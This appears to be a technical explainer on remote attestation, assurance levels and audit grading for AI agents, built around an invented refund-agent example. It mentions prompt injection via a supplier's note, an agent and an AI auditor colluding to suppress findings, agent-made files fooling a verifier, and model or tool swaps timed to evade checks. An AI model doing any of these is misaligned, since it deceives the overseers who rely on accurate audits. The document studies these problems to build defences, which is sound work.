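- A gateway checks each request against the shop's refund policy and signs its decision with a key in a TPM.
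- A tool proxy passes approved refunds to the payment service and signs a list of what it sent. Its key is in an ordinary file.

The shop's insurer, the relying party, wants to know which model wrote a particular refund request and whether every refund passed the policy check. It asks an outside verifier to examine the evidence.

### The checks in order

For the question about the model, the verifier could work through these steps:

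1. Fix the claim. "The model with this hash wrote this request" is specific enough to check, whereas "the agent is secure" is not.
2. List the evidence that the claim rests on. This claim needs the model server's hardware report, the hash of the weights (which the measured software recorded when it loaded them) and the server's signature on the request. It needs nothing from the gateway or the proxy.
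3. Check the signatures and the status of the keys. A chain of key certificates has to connect the report to the chipmaker, and every key in the chain must still be valid.
4. Compare the measurements with the reference values for the approved software and model.
5. Check freshness. The report is 4 minutes old, and the insurer accepts reports up to 10 minutes old.
6. Apply the policy that turns these findings into a level. On Ganesan's scale, a key in a TEE that also isolates the measured code earns AL3.
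7. Sign the result, which should include the claim, the level, the time and the name of the policy.

An early failure can make the later checks pointless. In the procedure that Voit and colleagues suggest for a machine with a TPM, the verifier stops if it has no fresh, signed evidence. Otherwise, it checks the hardware, and if the hardware fails, it doesn't check the software. Stopping there makes sense because compromised hardware could falsify any software measurement.

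Step 3 relies on *trust anchors*, the keys a verifier has chosen in advance to trust. If the verifier stores the chipmaker's key, it accepts every genuine chip, including one in an attacker's building. Birkholz and colleagues describe a narrower option, where the verifier stores only the keys of particular machines. A company could then trust the servers on its own premises but not identical servers elsewhere.

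In step 4, the verifier can check a measurement against a single reference value, a set of approved software images, or a range of accepted firmware versions. It can also compare two values within the evidence, such as the model's hash in the hardware report and in the signed request.

A verifier can check freshness in three common ways. A signed timestamp is the simplest, but it needs a trustworthy clock, and many TEEs can only read a clock outside the TEE. A nonce needs no clock, but a verifier with many machines has to remember one for each. The third method avoids this by using an epoch ID, which a distributor periodically sends to everyone. Machines include the latest epoch ID in their evidence, and the verifier checks that it is recent.

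None of these methods shows that the values inside the evidence are recent. If the model server started three weeks ago, a report it signed four minutes ago still contains a launch measurement from three weeks ago. The server could also change just after signing. A 10-minute limit therefore reflects how much delay the insurer will tolerate.

### Two routes to the relying party

Under the passport model, the model server would show the insurer a signed result it had already collected from the verifier. Under the background-check model, the insurer would forward the server's evidence to the verifier and wait for an answer.

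A background check gives the insurer a new answer each time, but Voit and colleagues list three drawbacks. The verifier may have to examine the same evidence again for every relying party. The insurer may see details of the server that the shop would rather keep private. And the insurer can't proceed until the verifier replies.

A passport avoids these problems, but it can go out of date, and somebody could present a copy of another machine's passport. The draft therefore requires the attester to sign the verifier's signature with a key that the verifier's result ties to the examined machine.

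Voit and colleagues also propose a combination in which the verifier issues results to the server at regular intervals. When the insurer wants to rely on a result, it sends the server a nonce, which the server signs together with the verifier's signature. The insurer can then tell how long ago the verifier examined the server. If the gap is too long or uncertain, the insurer treats the server as though the verifier had made no claims about it.

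The insurer decides what to do with the result, whichever route it takes. In the RATS architecture, a relying party such as the insurer assumes that a system doesn't comply until an authentic result satisfies the relying party's own policy. A cautious relying party can first ask the verifier for evidence about the verifier's own software.

In Ganesan's example of such a policy, an agent needs both AL2 and a human's approval to publish software. In Ganesan's design, a service checks the level near the end, after confirming that nobody has revoked the agent's credential, that the request is meant for this service, that the signature is valid and that a counter has gone up since the last request. If the counter hasn't gone up, somebody may have cloned the key, and the service revokes the credential whatever its level.

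### Eight findings instead of one grade

The draft by Voit and colleagues, known as AR4SI, sets out what a verifier's result should contain. Version 10 is from May 2026 and had an expiry date of 19 November, so its details may change. It doesn't define an overall level. The verifier instead reports on up to eight separate aspects of a system:

| Aspect | What the verifier judges |
|---|---|
| `instance-identity` | Whether it recognises this particular machine |
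| `configuration` | Whether the settings expose known vulnerabilities |
| `executables` | Which programs and files the machine has loaded into memory |
| `file-system` | Which files are in certain directories |
| `hardware` | Whether the chip and firmware are genuine |
| `runtime-opaque` | Whether other software on the machine can read its memory |
| `storage-opaque` | How the machine encrypts stored secrets |
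| `sourced-data` | Whether its data come from systems that have themselves passed attestation |

Each finding is a whole number from −128 to 127 that falls into one of four tiers. Numbers from 2 upwards have standard meanings, and numbers from −2 downwards are for reasons outside the standard.

| Tier | Standard values | Non-standard values | Example for `hardware` |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 to 1 | None | 0: too little evidence to judge |
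| Affirming | 2 to 31 | −2 to −32 | 2: genuine and supported |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | −33 to −96 | 32: genuine, but with known vulnerabilities |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | −97 to −128 | 97: unrecognised, although the verifier should recognise it |

Each aspect gets only one number, so the verifier must assign the most severe one that applies. For example, if the model server loaded only approved programs but one of them has a known bug, the `executables` finding could be 2 for an approved set or 32 for a set with known bugs, and the verifier must assign 32. Within a tier, a standard value takes precedence over a non-standard one.

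The numbers are codes for reasons, so a relying party can't average them or treat them as scores. It can also miss important differences if it looks only at the tier. For `executables`, 2 and 3 are both in the affirming tier, but 2 covers files loaded during and after start-up, while 3 covers only programs loaded during start-up. A server usually loads a model's weights after start-up, so an insurer that wants to know which model answered needs a 2.

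The verifier needs a further rule to turn these findings into a level. A policy for AL3 might require affirming values for `hardware`, `executables` and `runtime-opaque`. A machine with only a TPM could never meet it, because a TPM can't hide running software from the rest of the machine. Voit and colleagues say that a relying party may reject a finding that the hardware could not support, even if a verifier has signed it.

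*EAT Attestation Results*, a companion draft by Fossati, Voit and colleagues (2026), defines the signed message that carries the findings. The message has to include the time of issue and the build of the verifier's software. It can also name the policies that the verifier applied and include the original evidence, so that an auditor can reconstruct the decision. A system with several parts gets a separate set of findings for each, and the overall status can't be better than the worst of them.

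A verifier can give an overall status of "affirming" without having checked everything. In one example in the draft, a machine has two parts, a hardware platform and the protected workload running on it. The verifier recognises the workload's identity but makes no finding about its programs, perhaps because it has no reference values for them. Both parts are still "affirming", because a missing finding doesn't lower the status. The relying party has to complete the check itself, and it needs its own list of required findings to notice the gap.

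### When evidence is missing

A value of 0 in AR4SI means that the evidence was insufficient, and a relying party should treat it exactly like a missing entry. In AIREP, the protocol for records of AI decisions, Abak also separates the reasons why a record might not earn a higher class:

- A *failure* means that the verifier ran a check and the record did not pass.
- *Withheld* means that the verifier couldn't run a check because its operator hadn't supplied something it needed, or had supplied it in an unusable form.
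- A *caveat* is a warning that doesn't lower the class, such as a wrong algorithm label on a record whose signature is valid.

Suppose the gateway in the refund example signs its decisions as AIREP records. If somebody has revoked its key, the records fail a check and can't rise above Core, the lowest class. This applies even to records dated before the revocation, because whoever holds the key can write any date. If the verifier has no revocation list, the records also stay at Core, but the reason is "withheld". The insurer can fix that by obtaining the list, whereas a revoked key needs replacing.

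Under Abak's rule, an unevaluated check never counts as a pass. Otherwise, a shop could raise its level by hiding evidence. For example, a shop with a revoked key could keep the revocation list from the verifier, and a shop with an unapproved model could leave the model's hash unreported.

This rule is easy to break by accident. Joel Hillier tested his independent AIREP verifier on 18 cases, and its result differed from the expected answer in one. That case involved a revoked key, so the verifier stopped before checking the signature and reported the cryptographic check as "not evaluated", while the expected answer was "pass". Abak's project attributes the disagreement to an error in the expected answers.

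AIREP applies the same caution when it compares several records. If any comparison fails, the summary is "failure". If none fails but some are missing, unevaluated or indeterminate, the summary is "incomplete". It is "satisfied" only if every comparison succeeds. For example, without the proxy's list of refunds, the summary for the claim that every refund passed the policy check would be "incomplete", even if all the gateway's records were valid.

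### Sokolov's six terms

Few people who review an agent's actions can interpret `executables: 33`. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, proposes six plain terms that answer two separate questions:

| Question | Term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent have permission? | Authorised | A valid authority covered the action |
| | Unauthorised | The authority was missing, invalid or revoked |
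| | Indeterminate | The record is too incomplete or ambiguous to tell |
| Was the machine in the claimed state? | Attested | The evidence matches the reference values |
| | Contested | The evidence doesn't match them |
| | Expired | The evidence, or something needed to check it, is out of date |

A verdict has one term from each group, so it can show conflicts that a single grade could hide. For example, "Authorised, Contested" means that the agent's own record looks fine but the hardware report shows that the machine was running something else.

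"Attested" corresponds to AR4SI's affirming tier. "Contested" corresponds to the warning and contraindicated tiers when the evidence contradicts the reference values. "Expired" has no equivalent tier, because AR4SI handles time separately. None of these three machine terms covers the case where a verifier has fresh evidence but no reference value to compare it with. Sokolov calls that result inconclusive, and a reviewer would need a seventh term for it.

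Sokolov tested the three machine terms on a software imitation of a TPM. One of its registers held a stand-in for the model's measurement. The TPM signed its registers along with a nonce and the hash of an agent's recorded outcome, so that nobody could later attach a different outcome to the same signature. The four cases came out as intended:

- With the approved measurements and a fresh nonce, the verdict was "Attested".
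- After Sokolov changed the model's measurement, it was "Contested".
- When Sokolov replayed the first signed report against a new nonce, it was "Expired".
- When Sokolov paired the first report with a forged outcome, the signature check rejected it.

The test run shows that a verifier can tell the cases apart, but not that the method would withstand a real attacker. It used a software TPM, which doesn't protect its keys in hardware, and the model's measurement was a labelled hash, not the hash of a model file. Every test record was authorised, so the run covered only three of the nine possible verdicts.

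The first test used a minimal verifier written for it. In August, *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026) reported a second test using Veraison, an open-source verifier. Veraison affirmed the approved state and rejected a report in which Sokolov had altered one byte. When the measurements differed from the reference values, Veraison gave `executables` a score of 33, which is only a warning, but set the overall status to "contraindicated". A relying party that read only the `executables` score would have underestimated the problem.

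The second run also exposed a gap in step 5. Veraison's reference code for TPMs received a nonce for each session but never compared it with the nonce in the signed evidence. An old report with a valid signature and matching measurements could therefore have passed as current. This conclusion comes from how the code works, as Sokolov didn't submit an old report. The verifier can fix this by comparing the nonce in the evidence with the one it sent and rejecting the evidence if they differ. A relying party can't assume that a verifier makes this check just because the protocol includes a nonce.

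### Weak evidence can support a claim but not settle it

Claims about what an agent achieved are often harder to check than the evidence discussed so far, which either matches a reference value or doesn't. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that decides whether an AI agent completed its task. Language models break the agent's work into claims, then choose and run the checks, but ordinary code computes the verdict, so no language model can award a pass directly.

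For each check, the system specifies where the evidence has to come from. Some checks need only the recorded tool calls, while others need the delivered result itself. If a task requires working software, for instance, the verifier has to test the software, because a log entry recording that the tests passed isn't enough.

Evidence is also graded by strength. Decisive evidence can show that a claim is true or false. One weaker kind comes from a sound test of a narrower claim, with a list of the assumptions needed to extend the result to the full claim. Another comes from a careful reading of the code. Before using a weaker method, the verifier must record why the stronger ones are unavailable.

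If every required check succeeds but some of the evidence is weak, the verdict is "supported" rather than "verified". Weak evidence can't refute a claim either. In the refund example, a reviewer might read the proxy's code and find no way to send a refund without the gateway's approval. That would support but not verify the claim that every refund passed the policy check, because the reviewer could have missed something.

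Sun and colleagues tested the system on recorded attempts at command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark, five per task. In 36 tasks, some attempts had passed and others had failed. The system's top-ranked attempts included a passing one in 30 of these tasks, compared with 24 when the same language model simply scored the attempts and about 28 for the best published version of the scoring method.

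The verifier also caught an error that the benchmark had missed. The benchmark gave full marks to a program that was supposed to calculate a property of a matrix. The verifier tried the program on 4,083 matrices and found one for which the program's answer failed the test printed in the task.

But the strength rule works only if the system classifies its evidence correctly. In two tasks, the system marked a failed attempt "verified" because its checks relied on files that the agent had produced. The method is also slow, taking tens of minutes to check an attempt that took about three minutes to produce.

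### The refund agent's two levels

The verifier needs more evidence to answer the insurer's second question, whether every refund passed the policy check, than to answer the first. In this invented example, the shop's policy allows a refund only if the approved model requested it and the gateway approved the amount. The verifier therefore has to match each refund on the proxy's list with a request from the model server and a decision from the gateway.

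| Part | What it signs | Where its key is | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model server | Refund requests | In a measured TEE | AL3 |
| Gateway | Policy decisions | In a TPM | AL2 |
| Tool proxy | The list of refunds sent | In an ordinary file | AL0 |

Suppose the insurer gives a claim the lowest level of any part it depends on, a rule some people criticize. The claim about which model wrote the request depends only on the model server, so it earns AL3. The claim about every refund depends on all three parts, so it earns AL0. Anyone who copied the proxy's key could send a refund without the gateway's approval and sign a list that left out that refund.

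A claim at AL0 still has evidence behind it. The proxy's signature is valid, and the verifier knows how weakly the shop protects the key. If the proxy had sent no list, the claim about every refund would have earned no level. If the report from all three parts had been 11 minutes old instead of 4, neither claim would have earned a level until the insurer received a new report.

The shop can now work out which improvement would help:

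| Change | Which model wrote the request | Every refund passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | AL3 | AL0 |
| Move the gateway and its key into a measured TEE | AL3 | AL0 |
| Move the proxy's key into a TPM | AL3 | AL2 |
| Move the gateway, the proxy and their keys into measured TEEs | AL3 | AL3 |

Moving only the gateway into a TEE would probably cost more than giving the proxy a TPM key, and it wouldn't raise either level. With a TPM key, the proxy would reach AL2, the gateway's level, so the claim about every refund would rise to AL2.

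The shop should generate a new key inside the TPM, because a thief may already have a copy of the old one. The verifier also has to stop accepting the old key for new lists. Lists that the proxy signed with the old key stay at AL0. Even then, an administrator could alter the proxy's software and have the TPM sign a false list, because AL2 doesn't isolate that software.

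## How should the levels of many components combine into one?

In the refund example, the insurer gave each claim the lowest level of any part it depended on. The argument for this weakest-link rule is that attackers choose which part to attack. A thief who can copy the tool proxy's key from a file has no reason to attack the model server's TEE, so the TEE does nothing to protect the claim that every refund passed the policy check. The average of the three levels (AL3, AL2 and AL0) would be about 1.7, which would make the system look moderately well protected even though the key can be copied.

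The argument for taking the minimum level only works if defeating any one part is enough to defeat the claim. Suppose the shop's bank also signs a list of the refunds it paid, and the verifier uses that list instead of the proxy's. A thief with the proxy's key can no longer hide a refund, so the weakness of that key no longer affects the claim. A minimum over every available record would still give AL0, because it would include the proxy's. A verifier therefore has to work out which parts the claim needs before taking a minimum.

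### Three ways for an audit to fail

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* applies the weakest-link rule to audits of AI agents, including audits in which the auditor is also an AI agent. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade each audit from 0 to 3 on three axes. One is their evidence scale, which grades who could have altered the records. The other two grade who controls the auditor and how much technology the auditor shares with the audited system:

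| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What technology they share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model family and version, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, guardrails or hosting, but not the model version |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud provider |
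| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No learned component, and the auditor gets its data independently |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its grades on the three axes, because a failure on any one can produce an undeserved good report. An auditor under the company's control can sign whatever the company wants. An auditor that uses the same model as the audited system tends to miss what that system missed, and altered records can support any conclusion. So even an auditor appointed by a regulator would get a 0 overall if it ran the audited company's model on the agent's own account of its work.

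If either side keeps its technology secret, neither the grade for shared technology nor the overall grade can exceed 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander expect vendors to object, but they keep the cap because an auditor can't assume that undisclosed components differ from the other side's. Disclosure also has to cover what was running at the time. They cite a guardrail package that, as shipped, silently failed to load most of its rules, so an auditor would have learned little from its name and version.

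### Why shared technology matters

Suppose an agent and the AI model that audits it each miss one fault in ten. If their misses are independent, one fault in a hundred gets past both. If they always miss the same faults, one in ten gets past both, because the audit catches none of the faults that the agent missed.

Ghanem and Al-Bander model the cases in between with the *beta factor* from reliability engineering, which is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. They assume a beta factor of 0.90 for an auditor at grade 0 for shared technology, which means it catches only 9.9% of the faults the agent missed.

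Adding more auditors of the same kind may not help much. If the misses of n auditors have a correlation of ρ, the group is worth this many independent auditors:

```
n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)
```

With a correlation of 0.5, any number of auditors is worth fewer than two independent ones. In one study cited by Ghanem and Al-Bander, nine language models from seven families acted as judges and were worth about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Ghanem and Al-Bander use this to set the beta factor for grade 2 at 0.46, although those judges were rating text rather than auditing agents. The expected range for diverse electronic systems under the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 is 0.005 to 0.05. Switching to another vendor's model may therefore provide much less independence than it appears to.

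Taiko Toeda, who replicated the numerical study, showed that correlations between pairs of auditors aren't enough to determine how much a larger panel helps. In the paper's model, some faults are missed by every auditor of the same kind, and a panel of nine misses 4.64% of faults. In a different model that fits the same pairwise data, the panel misses only 0.94%. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this and note that only tests with panels of three or more could distinguish the two models.

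### What the model predicts

The numerical study imagines an agent that checks a company's invoices, and considers four kinds of fault:

- A hidden instruction in a supplier's note stops the agent from flagging a problem.
- The agent misses a duplicate invoice with altered payee details.
- An operator rewrites the log afterwards.
- The agent and an AI auditor secretly coordinate to suppress a finding.

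For each fault that the agent missed, the model multiplies the chance that the auditor catches it by the chance that the auditor reports it. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose these values:

| Grade | Chance of reporting a caught fault (control axis) | Chance of catching the fault (technology axis) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9.9% |
| 1 | 60% | 29.0% |
| 2 | 90% | 50.9% |
| 3 | 100% | 85.9% |

The evidence grade limits which faults an auditor can find. An auditor can find the first two faults from the provider's logs (evidence grade 1), but needs tamper-evident records (grade 2) to find the other two. Tamper-evident records always expose a rewritten log, and a deterministic check at technology grade 3 always catches the duplicate invoice.

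An attacker would pick the fault that the audit is worst at finding, so the most useful figure is the one for the worst class:

| Audit | Control, technology, evidence | Overall grade | Faults surfaced in the worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0% |
| External firm, same model family, tamper-evident records | (2, 0, 2) | 0 | 8.9% |
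| Regulator-appointed, different technology, provider's logs | (3, 3, 1) | 1 | 0% |
| Internal team, different technology, attested records | (1, 3, 3) | 1 | 51.6% |
| Proposed minimum for high-risk systems | (2, 2, 2) | 2 | 45.8% |
| External firm, different technology, attested records | (2, 3, 3) | 2 | 77.3% |
| Regulator-appointed, different technology, attested records | (3, 3, 3) | 3 | 85.9% |

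The external firm with the same model family catches 9.9% and reports 90% of that, which gives 8.9%. The internal team with different technology catches 85.9% but reports only 60% of that.

All these percentages are calculated from values that the researchers declared and nobody has measured in real audits. The catch rate at technology grade 3 is especially uncertain. If different AI models provide no more independence at grade 3 than at grade 2, the internal team's 51.6% falls to 30.6% and the external firm's 77.3% falls to 45.8%. The model also leaves out anything that human auditors find on their own, so the 8.9% is a poor guide to what a competent outside firm would find. The two zeros are more certain because they assume only that an auditor can't detect a rewritten log or secret coordination from records that the provider could have altered.

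### The minimum against four other rules

Ghanem and Al-Bander also test whether the minimum is a good way to combine the three grades. There are 64 possible combinations. For each one, they rescale the combined grade and the modelled worst-class result to run from 0 to 1, then check whether the grade gives the audit too much or too little credit:

| Rule | Too much credit | Too little credit |
|---|---|---|
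| Minimum | 26.6% of combinations | 23.4% |
| Mean | 92.2% | 4.7% |
| Product of the three grades | 15.6% | 34.4% |
| Full marks for (3, 3, 3), otherwise zero | 0% | 35.9% |

The fourth alternative, a weighted sum that counts control most heavily, gives too much credit in 90.6% of combinations. Averages give too much credit because a high grade on one axis can offset a zero on another. For example, (3, 3, 0) has a mean of 2 out of 3 but surfaces nothing in the worst class.

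This is a good case against averaging, but a weaker one for the minimum over the product. The product gives too much credit less often than the minimum, and it ranks audits by their worst-class results slightly better (a rank correlation of 0.71, against 0.69 for the minimum and 0.68 for the mean). Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the minimum partly because it is easy to read, and they point out that it gives too little credit less often than the other cautious rules.

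Even the minimum's advantage over the mean depends partly on the model's assumption that self-review never reports a fault. If self-review has a 20% chance of reporting one, the mean ranks audits better than the minimum does, at 0.68 against 0.58, though it would still hide a zero on another axis.

### What one grade leaves out

The weakest-link argument is about the real strength of each part, but the minimum is taken over labels, and a 2 for control needn't be as strong as a 2 for technology. In the model, an audit at (1, 2, 3) has its lowest label on control, where the auditor reports 60% of what it catches. Its technology has a higher label but is weaker, catching only 50.9%. This mismatch is why the minimum can give too much credit.

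Splitting a level renumbers the grades above it, which can change the overall grade. For example, splitting evidence grade 1 into two would move witnessed records from grade 2 to grade 3. An audit at (3, 3, 2) would then become (3, 3, 3), and its overall grade would rise from 2 to 3.

Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that their argument can't prove the labels are comparable, and they describe comparability as a requirement on the scheme. They also concede that a single grade discards information, so they require every audit report to publish all three grades, with the overall grade as a summary.

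The discarded information matters most in the middle of the scale. In the model, no audit with an overall grade of 0 finds more than 9.9% of faults in its worst class, and every audit with a grade of 2 or 3 finds at least 45.8%. Audits with a grade of 1 range from 0% to 51.6%. The internal team with different technology is at the top of that range, but its grade of 1 fails the proposed minimum for high-risk systems, even though the team does better than an audit that just meets that minimum.

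The minimum is therefore more useful as a first filter than for close comparisons between suppliers. Its usefulness as a filter also depends on which threats are in scope. If a provider might invent records before committing them to a log, every audit with an evidence grade below 3 reveals nothing in its worst class, including an audit that just meets the high-risk minimum.

### Keeping the findings separate

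In AR4SI, the draft standard for verifiers' results, Voit and colleagues keep the eight findings separate and let each relying party decide which must be affirming and which would disqualify a machine. A hospital could insist that other software can't read the machine's memory, while an insurer could care only about which programs the machine loaded. This suits a verifier whose results go to many relying parties with different needs, but each party has to know enough to write a policy.

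One of the eight findings, `sourced-data`, does reflect weaknesses in other machines. It is affirming only if all of a machine's essential data come from machines whose own latest results were affirming, with no warnings. If some of the data come from a machine that nobody has attested, the finding becomes a warning. In the refund example, an unattested model server would lead to a warning on the gateway that acts on its requests. The gateway's finding for its own hardware would stay the same, so the insurer could see where the problem came from.

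The companion draft by Fossati and colleagues allows both approaches by putting the overall status and the separate findings in the same message. A verifier may omit the findings only if the party requesting the check asks it to, and the draft recommends against asking. This default seems sensible because software can act quickly on the status and a person can still find out what lowered it.

NIST (2017) set a precedent for separate levels when it introduced three digital identity scales. According to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), the earlier single scale tied strong logins to strong identity checks, so an agency that wanted to protect an account well also had to collect personal information it might not need. With separate levels, a user can have a strong login under a pseudonym.

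Level 2 of the old scale also made little sense. NIST's analysis found that implementing it properly would mean combining a fairly thorough identity check with only a password. Federal rules prohibited that combination where personal information was involved.

### Ratings for each stage of development

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, present a prototype for outside assessors who examine how an organisation built and runs an AI system. The assessors interview staff, review data and documents, and rate about 40 topics from 1 ("lagging") to 4 ("industry-leading"). They rate the process and the outcome for each topic separately. The topics belong to five stages, from deciding what the system is for to monitoring it in use, and each stage gets its own rating:

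| What the assessors find | Stage rating |
|---|---|
| They lack the access to rate some topic | 1 |
| They can rate everything, and the lowest topic rating is 1 | 2 |
| The lowest topic rating is 2 | 3 |
| Every topic rating is 3 or 4 | 4 |

The overall rating is that of the weakest stage. The argument about attackers that supports a similar rule for audits doesn't transfer well here, because usually nobody is choosing which stage to exploit. With so many topics, a poor rating on just one can also decide the result. If the assessors can rate everything, a team that documented none of its modelling decisions gets an overall 2, the same as a team whose system does more harm than good.

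The rule for missing access prevents a company from improving its rating by withholding a document, but it puts access and quality on the same scale. A good system whose owner refuses to share one dataset gets a 1, while a system that the assessors know is below the industry's baseline gets a 2. AR4SI uses separate labels for these cases, "none" for the first and "contraindicated" for the second.

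Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed 11 people but didn't collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so their own rule, read strictly, would give both systems a 1. The interviews still revealed that the company had gone ahead with the tagging tool despite little evidence that it was technically feasible, and that the team hadn't adequately consulted the intended users.

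The five stage ratings are more useful than the overall one to the organisation that has to fix such problems. Managers who see a low rating for the first stage would know to look at the decision to build the tool, whereas an overall 2 could result from a problem at any stage.

### A separate score for behaviour

Some information about an agent changes too often to fit a fixed level. The draft *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (AGTP-TRUST; Hood, 2026) therefore keeps an agent's behaviour score separate from its identity tier. A verified Tier 1 agent with a poor record might score 0.30, while an unverified Tier 2 agent with a good record might score 0.85.

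The draft lets each issuer choose its own scoring formula, as credit bureaus do, so two issuers can give the same agent different scores. It recommends publishing the component scores. In its example, an agent scores 0.78 overall, with 0.95 for identity provenance, 0.80 for attestation, 0.70 for past behaviour and 0.85 for compliance. Those four numbers average 0.825, so the issuer must have used a formula other than a simple average.

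Hood advises issuers against a simple average because, as Ghanem and Al-Bander also argue, good results on one measure can make up for bad ones on another. Hood wants a low value for provenance or attestation to dominate the score instead. But this advice is hard to reconcile with keeping the two ratings apart. Provenance depends partly on how the agent's identity was verified, so an unverified Tier 2 agent should probably have a low provenance value, which would make a score of 0.85 unlikely.

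A score near the middle of the range is also ambiguous. The draft recommends that new agents start between 0.40 and 0.60, so a score of 0.5 could mean either a mixed record or no record. A score is therefore a poor substitute for a tier when a service decides whether to admit an agent. It is better suited to deciding how closely to supervise the agent after admission. For example, a service could require a person to approve an agent's larger payments when its score drops.

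## How long does a level stay valid?

A level describes a system as it was when a verifier examined it. In the refund example, the shop's model server was rated AL3 because it ran approved software in a TEE. If the verifier examined it at 9:00, then by 10:00 the shop could have installed a new model version, rewritten the system prompt or given the agent another tool. A thief could have copied one of the signing keys, or researchers could have published an attack on the chip.

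### What a new measurement would show

| Change | Does a measurement change? | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Yes, if the evidence includes a hash of the weights | Comparison with the reference value |
| Edited system prompt | Yes, if the evidence includes a hash of the prompt | Comparison with the reference value |
| Added tool | Yes, if the evidence includes a hash of the tool list | Comparison with the approved list |
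| New code behind a closed tool's old description | No | Notice from the tool's operator, or testing |
| Copied signing key | No | A revocation list, once somebody notices the theft |
| Newly found hardware flaw | No | A stricter policy, once the verifier learns of the flaw |

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a system that compares an agent's model, tool code and system prompt with the approved versions before calling the model. In tests, the system stopped every attack that swapped the model, poisoned a tool or replaced the system prompt. Without the comparison, the share of attacks stopped was 0% for swapped models, 81% for poisoned tools and 27% for replaced system prompts. The 27% were cases where the model itself refused. The prompt check can't catch malicious instructions hidden in a document the agent reads, because they leave the system prompt unchanged.

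A hardware flaw also leaves the measurements unchanged, but it can change whether the verifier accepts them. In tests reported in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), a modified program that still gave the approved program's identity failed verification because its measurement was different. The unmodified program passed every time under a loose policy on platform versions, but a stricter policy rejected six fresh hardware reports. A machine can therefore lose its level even though nothing on it has changed, because the verifier now requires newer firmware.

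### Keeping evidence current

| Mechanism | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random challenge (nonce) | A replayed report | A measurement made long before the signature |
| Signed timestamp | A report that is too old | A false time from an untrustworthy clock |
| Expiry date | Use of a result after its time limit | A change before the limit |
| Counter | A repeated or reordered message | A system that has stopped sending |
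| Signed heartbeat | A system that has gone silent | A compromised system that keeps sending |

A nonce shows that the machine signed its report after the verifier sent the challenge. To find out how old a measurement is, the verifier also needs to know how long the machine had held it. Birkholz and colleagues add the two periods:

```
maximum age = (time of check − time the verifier sent the nonce)
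            + (time of signing − time of measurement)
```

If the verifier sent the nonce 5 seconds ago and the server measured its weights 3 hours before signing, the measurement could be 3 hours and 5 seconds old. Their clocks don't have to agree, because the verifier times the 5 seconds and the server times the 3 hours. But the verifier has to trust the server to report the 3 hours honestly.

Veraison, an open-source verifier, never compared the signed nonce in a TPM's report with the session's nonce, though it does make this comparison for other hardware. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, found the gap in both of its TPM schemes but in none of the three other schemes audited. Veraison's signed result still contained the session's nonce, so the check appeared to have taken place. After Sokolov added the comparison, a report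 passed in its own session and failed when replayed in another. A fix that a contributor proposed in July 2026 makes the signed nonce available for comparison but doesn't include the policy that compares it.

An expiry time works only if the relying party checks it before every action. Suppose a result expires at 9:10 and the insurer opens a connection to the shop at 9:08. If the insurer approves a claim over the same connection at 9:30, it is relying on an expired result.

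Epoch IDs are shared markers that a distributor sends out periodically. An attacker who delays their delivery can make a verifier accept old evidence as current. Numbering the IDs exposes dropped or reordered ones, but not delayed ones.

### How long a change can go unseen

Suppose the verifier checks the model server every 10 minutes. The server passes at 9:00, and an administrator swaps the model one second later. The 9:10 check catches the swap, so the wrong model runs for almost 10 minutes. If the swap happens at a random moment and stays in place, the average delay before detection is half the interval, or 5 minutes.

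These figures assume that the server measures the model again for each check instead of signing the hash from start-up.

The relying party may learn of the problem even later. If the verifier's 9:00 result is valid for 15 minutes and nobody tells the insurer about the failure at 9:10, the insurer could rely on the old result until 9:15.

An administrator who knows the schedule can also swap the model at 9:01 and restore it at 9:09. Both checks pass, even though the wrong model ran for 8 minutes. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, address the same problem in small embedded devices, where malware can erase itself before the next check. With their system, RATA, the next attestation shows that the program changed after the previous one, even if the malware has since erased itself. RATA needs a real-time clock in one version but not in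 another.

Unpredictable checks also help. If the verifier checks at a random moment in each 10-minute period, a 4-minute swap within one period has a 40% chance of detection. An administrator who makes such a swap in ten periods has about a 0.6% chance of escaping detection every time.

Shorter intervals matter most for agents that can do damage quickly. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors AI agents on supercomputers and collects signed evidence of their actions every second. It detected all four kinds of attack in the tests, with a median delay of under a second. The verifier also sends random challenges so that a machine can't delay its reports.

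### MITRE's draft for continuous attestation

Many attestation systems check a machine only when it starts. The MITRE draft by Spina and colleagues proposes checking it for as long as it runs. The comment period for MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* ended on 31 August 2026, and a revised version is due to follow. The draft divides evidence into three layers:

| Layer | What the evidence covers | Possible verdicts |
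|---|---|---|
| Platform | The chip, firmware and debug setting, plus any GPUs | Pass or fail |
| Image | The operating system, containers, model files and other declared software | Pass or fail |
| Runtime | The kernel's memory, newly started programs and network connections | Pass, alert or fail |

A machine fails overall if it fails any layer. An alert warns the relying party without withdrawing trust, so an operator can learn what normal behaviour looks like before enforcing it. Operators can use only the first layer or the first two, but they must disclose which layers are active, because a pass from a machine without runtime checks means much less.

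The draft's *split verifier* separates collecting evidence from judging it. One component gathers the measurements, and another, the appraiser, compares them with the reference values. The first runs inside the TEE, and the appraiser runs either there or right next to it. A third component, the publisher, sends the signed verdict to the relying party.

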